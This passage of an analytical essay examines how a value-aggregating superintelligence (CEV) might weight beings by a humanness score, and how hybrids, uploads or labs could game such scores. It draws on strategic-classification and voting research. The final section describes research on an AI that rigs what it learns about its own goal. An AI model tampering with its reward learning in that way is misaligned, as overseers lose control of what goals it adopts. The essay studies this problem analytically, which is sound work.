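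An AI that reads minds instead of collecting ballots still has this problem if the beings it reads can edit their own preferences. Such a being can adopt the ranking it would otherwise have faked. The AI then reads that ranking correctly and reaches the result that the lie would have produced. So any lie that would help a voter corresponds to a change of values that would help a self-editing being, if it is willing to live with the new values.

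CEV does not use ranked ballots, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Yudkowsky wants strength of feeling to count as well, so that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The desert hybrid could therefore gain influence by editing itself to hold the same wish more strongly and with fewer doubts. A measure that compared only what beings want would not detect the change.

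Some rules resist exaggeration. Suppose three people want to leave 20, 50 and 80 per cent of planets wild, and the AI takes the average, which is 50. If the third person claims to want 100 per cent, the average rises to about 57. If the AI takes the median instead, the answer stays at 50. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied voters with single-peaked preferences, meaning each has a favourite point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. For such voters, the need to prevent misreporting justifies giving the median a central role.

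The median keeps this protection if voters have different fixed weights, but loses it if weight depends on position. If the 900 humans are spread evenly from −0.2 to 0.2 with a weight of 1 each, as baseline humans, and the 100 hybrids are at 0.9 with a weight of 0.1 each, the weighted median is 0.002. If the hybrids move to 0.05, their weight rises to 0.95 each and the median rises to 0.021, more than nine times as far from 0. The median depends only on which side of it each being is on, so the hybrids can move almost all the way to the human centre without losing their effect on the result. The median removes the reason to exaggerate, but it rewards moderation even more than the average does, because the best position is now just beyond the centre instead of halfway along the line.

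Bielous and Meir (2023), in *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line*, found the same kind of manipulation among proxies, who vote on behalf of others. Each follower gives their vote to the nearest proxy, so a proxy's weight depends on the position it declares. In one example, the proxies are at −1 and 1.5 and the only follower is at 0. The first proxy is nearer, so it gets the follower's vote and wins. If the second proxy instead declares a position just below 1, the follower switches and that position wins, which the second proxy much prefers to −1. Followers never gain by lying, but proxies often can by declaring a position closer to the median.

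Bielous and Meir show that this is often good for the group, because the result moves closer to what everyone would have chosen by voting directly. A proxy that moderates gains weight from real followers whom it now represents better. But a hybrid that moderates to raise its humanness score gains weight without representing anyone new, and that extra weight moves the result away from the human median.

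With several traits, an AI could take the median on each one separately. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes rules that prevent misreporting in several dimensions when preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one question doesn't depend on the answers to the others. The geometric median, which is the single point with the smallest total distance to all voters, protects less well against misreporting. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) shows that no fixed limit on the gain from misreporting holds in every case, though one probably holds when there are many other voters and they are independent. Neither approach would stop cosmetic conversion, because the hybrid's new taste in music would still raise its weight on deserts.

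### The cost of being different

Even if no one games the score, there is also a moral objection to weighting beings by how closely their values resemble human ones, because this rewards conformity and penalises moral change. Applied to everyone in 1750, the rule might have given a score of 1 to a slave trader with ordinary views for the time, and it would have given 0.4 to an early abolitionist at a distance of 0.6. She would even have had a reason to moderate her views, since she would have had slightly more pull on the result at a distance of 0.5.

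Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to allow for moral growth. People once accepted slavery and segregated buses, and he expects that they will come to see something we now consider normal as a crime. Extrapolation might lead a slave trader to adopt an abolitionist's view. But a measure of values applied before extrapolation would reduce the weight of the abolitionist, who already held that view.

Designers could exempt baseline humans from the test, but then only hybrids would lose weight in the aggregate for dissenting. A hybrid that found factory farming intolerable would receive less weight than a human who had never thought about it. The hybrid might score well under Yudkowsky's "humane" standard, but the examiners would need to know the result of humanity's moral growth before the AI had worked it out.

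A measure of values can also encourage people to change other people's values. Baum lists forcible assimilation as a way of manipulating a society's combined values. People who wanted to neutralise the hybrids could pressure them to convert completely. Each hybrid would then get a perfect score but would no longer shift the combined values. Baum argues that designers need a standard for telling good changes of values from bad ones, and that they can't take it from society's combined values, because the standard affects what those values turn out to be.

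Some supporters of extrapolated volition reply that they want to select by values, because they doubt that all of humanity would turn out kind after extrapolation. They would rather begin with better people than rely on the procedure to improve everyone. One suggestion is to extrapolate only Nobel laureates, excluding Peace Prize winners. Critics answer that laureates stand out mainly for intelligence, which extrapolation is supposed to add anyway, and that a small group with similar backgrounds and large egos could all go wrong in the same way. Yudkowsky opposes giving anyone a larger vote, but he mentions a fallback that would remove volitions that include no concern for others.

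This reply is a stronger argument for selecting for kindness than for likeness to humans. The two criteria give different results whenever ordinary people are cruel, as with the slave trader. Selecting for kindness would also make some gaming harmless, since a hybrid that really became kind to gain weight would be what the designers wanted. But the designers would have to decide what kindness is and impose their answer on everyone else.

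A better defence of weighting minds by their likeness to people is that artificial minds can differ from people far more than people differ from one another. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, fairly tight cluster among all possible minds, with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as close neighbours. An artificial mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Reducing that mind's weight doesn't seem like punishing a dissenter, especially if a laboratory chose its goal.

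If the scale is wide enough to include the sand-counter, all human moral disagreement might fit within 0.02 of it. The abolitionist would then lose at most 2 per cent of her weight, which largely answers the conformity objection. But the wider scale protects dissenters only by making scores depend very little on the questions on which people most often disagree. A laboratory could therefore build hybrids that took its side in some human dispute but were otherwise ordinary, and they too would lose at most 2 per cent.

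### Hard to change, harder to judge

How hard it is to raise the score depends mostly on the mind being scored. Ines can't decide to stop loving her children, and even small changes in what she cares about might take her years. A hybrid that stores its preferences as editable data could change them in a moment. Human-like minds may also protect their goals less carefully. Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their values drift.

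A value measure does better than substrate or behavioural measures at making gaming change what a being wants, but only if the being converts its values completely and permanently. A being that converts partially gives up some of its original goal to gain influence for the rest. It gives up nothing it cares about if the conversion is cosmetic, and gives up its original goal only for a while if the conversion is temporary.

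Even a perfect reading of a being's values does not show why it holds them, so examiners could look for patterns across the population instead. If many beings were maximising their pull on the weighted average, they would cluster around 0.5, as those further from humanity moved closer and those nearer to it moved away. Cosmetic conversion would leave minds that were ordinary in nearly every respect and extreme in one. But many sincere activists also fit that description, and a being might be at 0.5 because of how it grew up.

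A value measure works well for Ines and an upload. If they still want what they wanted before, both should score near 1, whatever they are made of. It works less well for baseline humans with unusual values, such as hermits, people who feel little empathy, and members of small cultures whose customs differ from the majority's. Infants are even harder to score, because they haven't yet formed most of the values that examiners would compare.

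## Would the extrapolation itself cancel the gaming?

Every trick described so far takes place before the AI extrapolates anybody, so a trick that fools the examiners might still achieve nothing. A being's wiser, extrapolated self might give up the extra weight, or the wiser selves might agree so widely that weight seldom affects the outcome. The designers could also have the AI delete scheming thoughts, or extrapolate each being from the self it had before it changed.

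### Handing the weight back

One of Yudkowsky's examples gives this hope some support. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he is acting from hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition. A hybrid that grew idle neurons because it feared losing votes might likewise be ashamed of them after long reflection.

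Readers debated this point under *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a short story by Wei Dai on LessWrong. In the story, Dr Evil uploads himself a week before CEV is due to run and stores a trillion compressed copies, each with a slightly different experience so that it might count as a separate person. This leaves the rest of humanity with less than 1 per cent of the weight. One reader replied that Dr Evil is human, so his extrapolated volition shouldn't be that bad and might even prefer to undo the trick. Another thought it safer to assume that he would still be evil after reflecting. A third, Carl Shulman, doubted that moral philosophy does much to change desires such as the wish for status, even in very intelligent people interested in it.

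A hybrid with a much better conscience than Dr Evil's might also keep the weight it gained. Suppose Ines grows neurons to raise her score of 0.4, and her wiser self concludes that 0.4 was an insult because she had been human all her life. She would then see the neurons as correcting the examiners' mistake. So whether a wiser self gives the weight back depends on whether it thinks its natural score was fair, and the beings with the lowest scores have the most reason to think theirs wasn't.

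Relying on conscience also rewards those who lack one. If the AI asked each extrapolated self how much of its weight it had gained honestly, only the scrupulous hybrids would give any up.

### Where weight matters

Weight makes no difference when everyone agrees. According to Arbital, nearly all extrapolated humans would probably object to an AI turning them into paperclips, but they would not agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the first and let people choose their own toppings. Baum argues more generally that the method of combining values is irrelevant where there is consensus. If all 1,000 beings in the earlier example want a cure for a disease, the AI will look for one whatever their weights.

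Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to increase agreement, because some disputes come from factual mistakes or from impulses that people would rather not have. He also suggests that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

Some conflicts would probably remain after extrapolation. Suppose the 900 baseline humans still split 480 to 420 on some question, and the 100 hybrids side with the 420. At their natural score of 0.4, the hybrids add 40 and their side loses 480 to 460. If they have all gamed their scores up to 0.7, they add 70 and their side wins 490 to 480. At least 34 of them would have to give up their extra weight to restore the result under natural scores.

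The effect lasts longer if the question is whether hybrids should count fully. Once their side has won, each hybrid has a weight of 1, and the next round comes out at 520 to 480.

| Round | Other side | Hybrids' side | Larger side's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest weights | 480 | 460 | 51.1% |
| After gaming | 480 | 490 | 50.5% |
| Next round, if hybrids have won full weight | 480 | 520 | 52.0% |

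This vote is a simplification, because CEV would also take into account how strongly and clearly each being wants something. The hybrids' side would win without gaming if they cared more than 1.5 times as much about the question as the humans did, and would lose even with gaming if they cared less than about 0.86 times as much. The AI's uncertainty matters too. Yudkowsky imagines an extrapolation that could only place the share of people who agree between 78 and 82 per cent. With that margin of error, an AI could not tell which side had won by 490 to 480, and he would want it to leave the question open.

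Other designs are closer to a plain vote. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* discusses an AI that picks whichever outcome beats every other in one-on-one votes among billions of extrapolated humans. With two options, this is a majority vote.

An AI that acted only when 60 per cent of the weight agreed would do nothing in any of the three cases in the table. But this rule only changes which questions gaming can decide. If between 512 and 523 humans sided with the hybrids, gaming would raise their side to the 60 per cent threshold. If between 564 and 581 humans wanted something the hybrids opposed, gaming would let the hybrids block it.

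Yudkowsky also had second thoughts about requiring broad agreement to change the process itself. He was happy to require compromise on ordinary rules, but feared that requiring "unrealistic unanimity" on the rules for making rules would lock in the programmers' first attempt. He would let a majority decide whether chimpanzees join the next round. So CEV might offer the least protection against gaming when deciding who counts, where gaming has the most lasting effect.

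### Weights come first

An AI could ask the extrapolated selves whether gamed weight should count, but it would need weights to combine their answers. The blogger Scott Alexander ran into this problem in the comments on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*. He suggested that the AI commit to killing the clones of anyone who copied himself a trillion times. Anyone who understood the AI would then see no point in making the copies, and utility (the total satisfaction of everyone's wishes) would be higher. Dai asked whose utility the AI would use, given that Dr Evil's copies already had 99 per cent of the weight. Alexander agreed that the AI might deter later attempts but would not act against this one.

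This problem is general, because a process can only reconsider who has standing by using the rules it started with, as Seth Baum argued about votes on who gets a vote. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) agree in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's preferences still requires a moral choice about whose preferences to include. If the AI sets weights by a humanness score, the designers have already made that choice, and the hybrids have already responded to it.

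Yudkowsky accepts a similar limit. Nobody can define wisdom by asking what definition they would choose if they were wiser, because the question already uses the word. The AI can instead ask what definition people would choose if they knew more and thought faster, extrapolate them towards it, and then ask again. Repeating this might correct a bad starting definition, and Yudkowsky thinks that all satisfactory starting definitions may lead to essentially the same result. But he says they may instead settle into "different self-consistent attractors", stable results that are each best by their own standards.

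The example has two such results. If the hybrids start with honest weights, the beings reject full weight for hybrids by 480 to 460, and asking again gives the same answer. If the hybrids start with gamed weights, the beings accept full weight for them, and asking again gives a larger majority. The same beings with the same wishes can therefore end up under either rule. After the first gamed round, six humans on the hybrids' side could reverse the result by changing their minds, but after the next round it would take 21.

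Yudkowsky isn't troubled by multiple stable results, provided each would be a good place to live. That is reasonable if a programmer's arbitrary choice decides between them, but harder to accept if one group gamed the score to get the starting point that suited it.

Honest weights aren't neutral either. The 480 could use their victory to remove the hybrids' remaining weight, making the next vote 480 to 420. Baum raises a similar worry about posthumans, people enhanced well beyond the present human range. A poll found that most Americans opposed a range of enhancements, so an AI that counted only present humans might prevent posthumans from existing.

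One reader of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* proposed extrapolating a small group of moral philosophers first, and letting them decide only how to weight everyone else. Another asked who would choose the philosophers and jokingly suggested an even smaller group. Somebody has to make the first choice, but some choices are easier to manipulate than others. A hybrid can't raise its weight in a group it doesn't belong to, though a laboratory might still try to influence who gets in.

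### Deleting strategic thoughts

Arbital describes a three-stage process that removes some scheming from the extrapolation. It is meant for a case in which 90 per cent of humanity turn out to be "selfish bastards" who, even after extrapolation, would happily own artificial people as slaves. The stages are:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth as if nobody were going to check the result. If an extrapolated person worries about a check, the AI deletes the worry and continues as though they had never had it.
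2. The AI extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. They can approve or reject the first result but not amend it. The AI deletes any thought that the fallback or a fresh start might suit them better, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. If they approve it, the AI acts on it.
3. If they reject it, the AI turns to the fallback. It extrapolates everyone again, but discards the parts of their decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. It again deletes any strategic thoughts about passing the check. The contributors then vote on the new result. If they approve it, the AI acts on it, and if not, it shuts down safely and people decide what to do next.

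Without the deletions, extrapolated people who expected a check could adjust their wishes to pass it. The check would then influence the result even if the contributors never rejected anything.

Hybrids game the score before the extrapolation begins. The AI can delete a hybrid's thoughts about why it grew 70 billion idle neurons, but the neurons still count towards its score. A hybrid that changed its values to gain weight may have no strategic thoughts left to delete, because it now sincerely holds the new values.

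Deletion might affect the vote on whether hybrids should count fully. Some hybrids may want full weight mainly to win later votes, and the AI could remove that motive. But some of the 480 humans may oppose it mainly to protect their own share, and a fair procedure would have to remove their motive too. It is hard to predict which side would lose more support.

The contributors would probably stop Dr Evil if his trillion copies wanted something horrible. They would have less reason to reject a tolerable future that the hybrids' side had won by 490 to 480, because they are not judging whether everyone got their weight fairly. The fallback would remove the purely selfish motives of some gamers, but not the motives of a hybrid that gamed the score for a cause it thought would help everyone.

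The check also has a weighting problem. Arbital suggests measuring contributions by some mix of what people achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did relative to what they could have done. A laboratory that wanted its hybrids to prevail could fund the project and gain influence over the check too.

### Reading an earlier self

The designers could try to undo gaming by having the AI extrapolate each being from what it was before the modification. If a hybrid had given up part of its wish to cover the deserts, the AI would ignore the change and start from the whole wish.

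The AI would also have to take the being's weight from the earlier self. If it combined the desert hybrid's old wishes with the full weight earned by complete conversion, the hybrid would get the same reward as from converting temporarily, without having to change back. If the AI takes both the wishes and the weight from the earlier self, the hybrid has the same influence as if it had never changed. This also prevents gaming with idle neurons, since the earlier self did not have them.

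So this defence could cancel the gaming completely, but the AI has to know which earlier self to read. Just before her latest implant, Ines scored a little more than 0.4. Before her stroke she scored 1, but she had none of the experiences of the next twenty years and may have wanted different things. The AI could choose to undo only the changes that a being made to raise its score, but then it would have to judge motives, and Ines may have had several reasons for one operation.

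Some beings have no earlier self whose wishes could be extrapolated. Before the laboratory trained its hybrid, there were only some neurons and an untrained network. Baseline humans also change, through schooling, illness and medicine, and a rule that undid every change would take them all back to infancy.

The designers therefore have to choose a date at which the AI reads the earlier self. The date must be in the past, because beings could change themselves before a future one, so this defence is a form of cut-off date. The extrapolated selves can't choose the date, because the AI needs it before it can extrapolate anyone.

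## Which changes to the scoring rule reduce gaming, and at what price?

Designers who prefer to score beings as they are now can still make weight depend less on the score, combine several measures, hide the scoring rule, make it stricter, or try to reward real change. Most of these defences reduce gaming to some extent, but each leaves someone worse off, often Ines.

### Flatter weights

Under a flatter rule, each extra point of score adds less weight. Suppose weight is 0.5 + 0.5s instead of s. A baseline human still gets a weight of 1, but a being that scores 0 now gets 0.5. In the example of 900 humans and 100 hybrids with a natural score of 0.4, a rise in score now earns a hybrid half as much as before, so each hybrid raises its score to 0.55 instead of 0.7 and spends 0.011 instead of 0.045.

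The flatter rule doesn't reduce the hybrids' influence, though. Even if none of them games the score, it gives each a weight of 0.7 and the group 7.2 per cent of the total, the same share they would have reached by gaming the steeper rule. If they game the flatter rule, their share rises to 7.9 per cent.

In return, the hybrids waste less and the scores become more informative. A hybrid with a natural score of 0.4 that finds change easy (k = 1) now presents 0.55, so it no longer overtakes one with a natural score of 0.6 that finds change hard (k = 4), which presents 0.64. In the mixed group, where half the hybrids have k = 1 and half have k = 4, natural scores now account for 76 per cent of the variance in presented scores, up from 44 per cent.

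Frankel and Kartik prove that designers who want accurate estimates should give manipulable data less weight than the best fit to that data suggests. In one of their examples, natural scores and gaming ability vary equally and independently. Designers who took scores at face value would use a slope of 1, raising their estimate by one point for each point of score. After seeing people respond, they would lower the slope and re-estimate until they settled at 0.68, which best fits the data produced under that slope. The most accurate slope is 0.59. Going slightly below 0.68 loses almost no accuracy from underusing the data, and it reduces gaming enough to make the data noticeably more informative. As a fraction of the variance in natural scores, the average squared error is 0.29 at a slope of 0.59 and 0.32 at 0.68. At a slope of 1 it is 1, the same as ignoring the score and giving everyone the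 average.

The same formula gives a best slope of about 0.56 for the mixed group of hybrids, so 0.5 is a reasonable choice. As an exception, the best slope can exceed 1 when gaming is mild and the beings that are least human are also the best at it, as hybrids may be, because gaming then squeezes the scores together. Gaming in the mixed group is too strong for this exception to apply.

Designers also have to keep the rule flat after it has reduced gaming. Scores are more reliable when people game less, so with the slope set at 0.59, the data would justify raising it to 0.74. A later round of extrapolation could make that change, and hybrids that expected it would keep gaming. But binding every later round to the flat rule would conflict with Yudkowsky's wish that people be able to revise the starting procedure.

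The rule can be flattened without giving hybrids so much weight, because Frankel and Kartik let designers subtract a constant as well as lower the slope. A weight of 0.125 + 0.5s would give each hybrid 0.4 after gaming. But a baseline human would get only 0.625, so the designers would have to exempt humans and give them 1 to bring the hybrids' share back to 4.3 per cent. Any hybrid that could reach a score of 1 and pass as human would then get 1 too. Raising its score from 0.4 to 1 would use up 0.18 of the benefit and leave 0.12, compared with 0.109 if it stopped at 0.55. Every hybrid would therefore raise its score to 1, and together they would hold 10 per cent of the weight. To prevent this, the exemption has to depend on something other than the score.

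Giving everyone equal weight removes the reason to raise the score, and Ines keeps her whole vote. But the hybrids get 10 per cent, and a laboratory gains a full vote with each new hybrid it builds. Giving hybrids no weight avoids this, but it excludes minds that may have a good claim to a say and leaves them with a strong reason to pass as human.

| Rule | Hybrid's weight without gaming | Hybrid's weight with gaming | Hybrids' share with gaming | Cost to each hybrid |
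| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight equals score | 0.4 | 0.7 | 7.2% | 0.045 |
| 0.5 + 0.5 × score | 0.7 | 0.775 | 7.9% | 0.011 |
| Equal weight for all | 1 | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| No weight for hybrids, none of whom can pass as human | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

### Counting the lowest of several measures

Designers could measure both tissue and conduct and count only the lower score. Suppose a hybrid naturally scores 0.4 on both, and the two are equally hard to raise. It must raise both to gain anything, so each step takes twice the effort and it stops at 0.55. The hybrids' share reaches 5.8 per cent, without the designers conceding anything in advance. Each hybrid puts in 0.0225 of effort, half as much as under a single measure but twice as much as under the flatter rule.

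Counting the lowest result also makes better use of a measure that is hard to game. Suppose tissue has a k of 4 and conduct a k of 1. A tissue test alone would let the hybrid gain 0.075. If the designers add a conduct test and average the two results, the hybrid works mostly on its conduct and gains 0.094, so the second test makes the score easier to raise. If they count the lower result instead, the hybrid gains only 0.06.

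These figures assume that the hybrid starts at the same level on both measures. Ines scores 0.4 for tissue but near 1 for conduct and values. Averaging the three gives her 0.8, while taking the lowest gives her 0.4, the same as a hybrid that is equally unlike humans in every way. If the lowest score counts, she has only one score to raise, so her incentive to game it is as strong as if the designers measured nothing else. A being that is human in only one respect gets almost no credit for it under this rule. An upload falls short in only one respect, yet its score drops from 0.67 with an average to 0.

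Using more tests also increases the number of people wrongly marked down. If three tests each wrongly mark down 1 per cent of baseline humans, and the errors are independent, about 3 per cent will fail at least one. Among eight billion people, that is nearly 240 million, compared with 80 million for a single test.

### Secret rules and lotteries

Keeping the scoring rule secret seems to have fewer drawbacks. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) tested secrecy in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, using 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. They simulated a lender that had raised its standards because it expected applicants to know the rule and respond to it. Applicants knew the rule in one condition, and in another each had to guess it from other people's results.

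Secrecy made the lender less accurate. When applicants had seen only a few results, its error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than under the open rule. With 4,096 results each, it was still about 4 points higher, because many applicants changed the right things but stopped just short of the new standard. When information was scarcest, about half of the qualified applicants who would have passed under the open rule failed under the secret one. One applicant would have got the loan by leaving her application alone, but nearly all her contacts on the site had been refused, so she drew the wrong conclusion, changed her application and was refused. Applicants with few contacts were especially likely to be harmed this way.

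The comparison makes secrecy look somewhat worse than it is, because the lender wrongly assumed that everyone knew its rule. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy made a lender more accurate. Loan applicants can learn from earlier decisions, but if an AI read every being once, there would be no earlier decisions to study.

Even if the scoring rule were secret, some people would know it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) object in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that secrecy creates inequality between insiders and everyone else. Here the insiders would include the designers and any laboratory that worked with them, and a laboratory is best placed to use a leak. After the first round, outsiders could start to work out the rule too. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit data to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA,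 the country's main credit-scoring company.

Partial secrecy is a compromise between publishing a rule and hiding it. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study lenders and employers that must treat groups fairly and can either publish or hide the fairness requirement they use. They prove in their model that hiding the requirement reduces the number of qualified people accepted and raises everyone's costs. They propose publishing a list of possible requirements without revealing which one applies, and in their experiments this worked better than full disclosure or full secrecy. However, the applicants gradually learn the real requirement over repeated rounds.

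Designers of a humanness score could instead publish several measures and choose one by lottery on the day. With two measures that are equally hard to raise, a hybrid that cares about its average weight would raise each by 0.15, the same as if the lower one counted. Ines would do much better, with a one-in-three chance of 0.4 and a two-in-three chance of nearly 1. But for a being that cares about its average weight, a lottery is equivalent to averaging the measures, so it again rewards working on whichever is easiest to raise. The designers would also have to draw separately for each being, because a single draw for everyone could decide whether uploads had any say in the future.

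Other proposals make acceptance random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) examines rules that give each person a probability of passing, and *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) lets the designer choose at random among several rules. Randomness can help by softening a sharp pass mark, but a graded weight already does that without leaving anyone's vote to chance. With a graded weight, adding random errors to the readings wouldn't reduce gaming, because each extra point of score would still bring the same weight on average.

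The larger problem with secrecy is political. Arbital calls for a boundary that most parties could agree on, and they cannot agree to a rule they haven't seen. Nobody could check whether the designers had written the rule to favour themselves. The designers could deposit a sealed copy and open it after the reading to prove that they hadn't altered the rule, but by the time anyone could object to its contents, a superintelligence might already be acting on the result. A lottery among published measures avoids this problem.

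### Higher standards and audits

Raising a pass mark can stop gaming, but it also makes passing harder for honest beings. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* defines the "social burden" of a rule as the average cost to a qualified person of passing. It proves, under fairly general assumptions about costs, that this burden increases whenever an institution toughens its rule to become more accurate against gaming.

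In the earlier example with a vote worth 0.02 and a pass mark of 0.8, the designers could block gaming by raising the mark to 1. But a hybrid with a natural score of exactly 0.8, which deserves to pass, would then have to spend 0.02 to do so, the full value of its vote. If the deserving hybrids' natural scores are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, they would spend a third of the value of their votes on average, compared with nothing under the old mark.

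The burden also falls unequally. The same paper examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Under every assumption the researchers tested about how hard it is to raise a score, a higher standard widened the gap between what creditworthy borrowers in the two groups would have to do to qualify. A humanness score might do the same to people with implants, if the honest ones among them start further below the standard.

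Groups can also differ in how hard they find it to change. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that when an institution applies one rule to two such groups, its best rule wrongly admits some members of the group that changes more easily and wrongly excludes some members of the other. This happens even if the institution knows how hard it is for everyone to change. Suppose the designers set the mark at 0.95. Hybrids with k = 1 can reach it from 0.75, so some get a vote they don't deserve. Those with k = 4 can reach it only from 0.85, so some who deserve a vote don't get one. If k is lower for hybrids with rich owners, the rule favours the rich.

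Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidising the poorer group's costs left both groups worse off and benefited only the institution. In the example, if the designers subsidised the second group until it too had a k of 1, they could set the mark at 1 and make no errors. But every hybrid between 0.95 and 1, which used to pass without changing anything, would then have to pay to pass. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) reports a better result for subsidies that cover real improvement but not manipulation. In its model, the difference between the groups' costs shrinks to zero as the subsidy grows.

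Audits look better in theory than most of these defences. Suppose auditors catch half of the hybrids that game and return them to their natural scores. A rise in score is then worth half as much, so each hybrid again raises its score only to 0.55. After the audit, the hybrids' average score is 0.475 and their share is 5.0 per cent. No deserving being faces a higher standard, and the designers don't have to give hybrids extra weight in advance.

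This works only if auditors can recognise gaming, which is hard when a hybrid has merely added idle neurons. Honest beings would still need evidence of their honesty. Ines would have to produce records of twenty years of operations and explain why she had each one, and she might lose part of her vote if a single file were missing.

### Rewarding real change

Designers could try to make real improvement the easiest way to gain weight, rather than try to prevent change. According to *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), earlier research found that this is possible only if some way of improving yields more for the effort than every way of gaming. A combination of measures can help even when gaming takes little effort.

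Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a student whose grade depends on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 3 points to that mark alone. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If both count equally, studying adds 4 points and each kind of cheating adds 3, so the student studies. Studying remains the best choice as long as neither mark counts for more than two-thirds of the grade. If each kind of cheating added 5 points instead of 3, no choice of weights would make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever any reasonable rule can encourage the right effort, a weighted sum can too.

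Living among people for a year might improve both a hybrid's conduct and its values. A program that chooses the hybrid's gestures would raise only its conduct score, and a cosmetic conversion would raise only its value score. A combined score could therefore reward living among people if doing so raised each score at least half as efficiently as the corresponding trick. Living among people probably wouldn't meet that condition for a hybrid that could install either trick in an afternoon.

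Repeated readings give people more reason to improve instead of gaming the score. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a series of tests in which people can move up or down a level each time. Gaming costs less per unit than improving, but improvement partly lasts until the next test, while gaming has to start again. If c is the unit cost of improving, γ the share of the improvement that lasts, and β how much a person values the next period compared with this one, the long-run cost of improving is (1 − βγ)c. With β and γ both at 0.9, that is 0.19c, so improving can be the better choice even if it costs five times as much as gaming. If gaming costs less than 0.19c, no set of tests will make people prefer improving.

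The levels also have to suit the people taking the tests. When the model has a single, moderately high pass mark, people close to the mark improve, people further away cheat, and those furthest away give up. Huang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a well-chosen series of levels can lead people to reach arbitrarily high standards through honest effort alone.

The result depends on the assumption that gaming must be repeated for each reading. Rented neurons and a performance for the examiners do have to be repeated, but a hybrid that buys neurons and keeps them alive, or edits its preferences once, keeps its higher score with little further spending or effort. If gaming lasts as long as improvement, the long-run spending or effort it requires falls by the same factor, and improvement loses its advantage. Repeated readings also come too late for the first round, which may settle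 the rules for all later rounds.

If designers expect some of the changes to be real improvements, they shouldn't make the rule as strict as they would against pure gaming. Shrivastava and colleagues show that the best pass mark then lies between the mark that suits people who never respond to the rule and the one that blocks every undeserved pass. In the low-stakes example, it would be between 0.8 and 1. They assume that people with better features are more likely to be qualified, even when people change those features on purpose, but idle neurons would break that assumption.

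Designers can easily misjudge which changes are real improvements. Miller and colleagues mention employers who reward punctuality, which evidence suggests doesn't make workers more productive, even though it seems as if it should. With humanness, designers would first have to say what they wanted more of.

They might decide that a being is human to the extent that human tissue does its thinking. Ines could then improve by replacing her implants with neurons, even if she lost twenty years of memories. Or they might decide that being human means taking part in human life. Then she has nothing to improve, and a hybrid could become more human by keeping friends for decades or nursing one of them through an illness.

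Many people would probably say that being human depends on having human parents and a human childhood. On that view, Ines is as human at seventy as she was at fifty, and the laboratory's hybrid can never become human. Every change it makes to raise its score is gaming, but no such change would work if the score depended only on how each being began.

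## What would fixing eligibility at a past date achieve, and what would it cost?

A rule based on origins would stop beings from raising their scores by altering themselves, because nobody can change how they began, but laboratories could respond by making new beings whose origins earn more weight. A cut-off date in the past prevents both. If only facts from before 2026 decide who is eligible and how much they count, an existing hybrid that grows neurons in 2030 gains no weight from them, and a hybrid that a laboratory builds in 2030 has no weight.

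In the earlier model, a hybrid raised its score until the cost of the next step, k(s − h), equalled the gain, b. Once a past date has fixed its weight, raising its score gains it nothing, so its best choice is to stay at its natural score whatever b and k are. The 100 hybrids remain at 0.4, hold 4.3 per cent of the weight and spend nothing on raising their scores. A past date removes the gain at any stakes, whereas flatter weights and audits only shrink it, so gaming can still be worthwhile under them if the stakes are high enough.

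Some cryptocurrency projects use a short-term version of this defence, counting votes from a snapshot of everyone's holdings at an earlier moment. Beanstalk instead let people vote in proportion to their current deposits. On 17 April 2022 an attacker took out about $1 billion in flash loans, which must be repaid within the same transaction, and used the money to gain more than two-thirds of the votes. That was enough to pass a proposal sending Beanstalk's funds to the attacker, who repaid the loans and kept more than $70 million. The borrowed money would not have appeared in an earlier snapshot. A snapshot would also defeat a hybrid that rents neurons for the week of the reading, as long as the hybrid didn't know the snapshot's date beforehand.

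### Uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formally describes when an AI that is still learning its goal while it acts can tamper with what it learns. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, but medicine is worth only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor, so the child would rather hear "banker".

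If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning "uninfluenceable". If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, and the learning is "riggable". In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, so the chance of "banker" is one half whoever the child asks. The child can't make either career more likely, but the choice of parent still decides the result when the parents disagree.

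In symbols, let h be everything the learner has done and seen, μ a way the world might be, and R a possible goal. Learning is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

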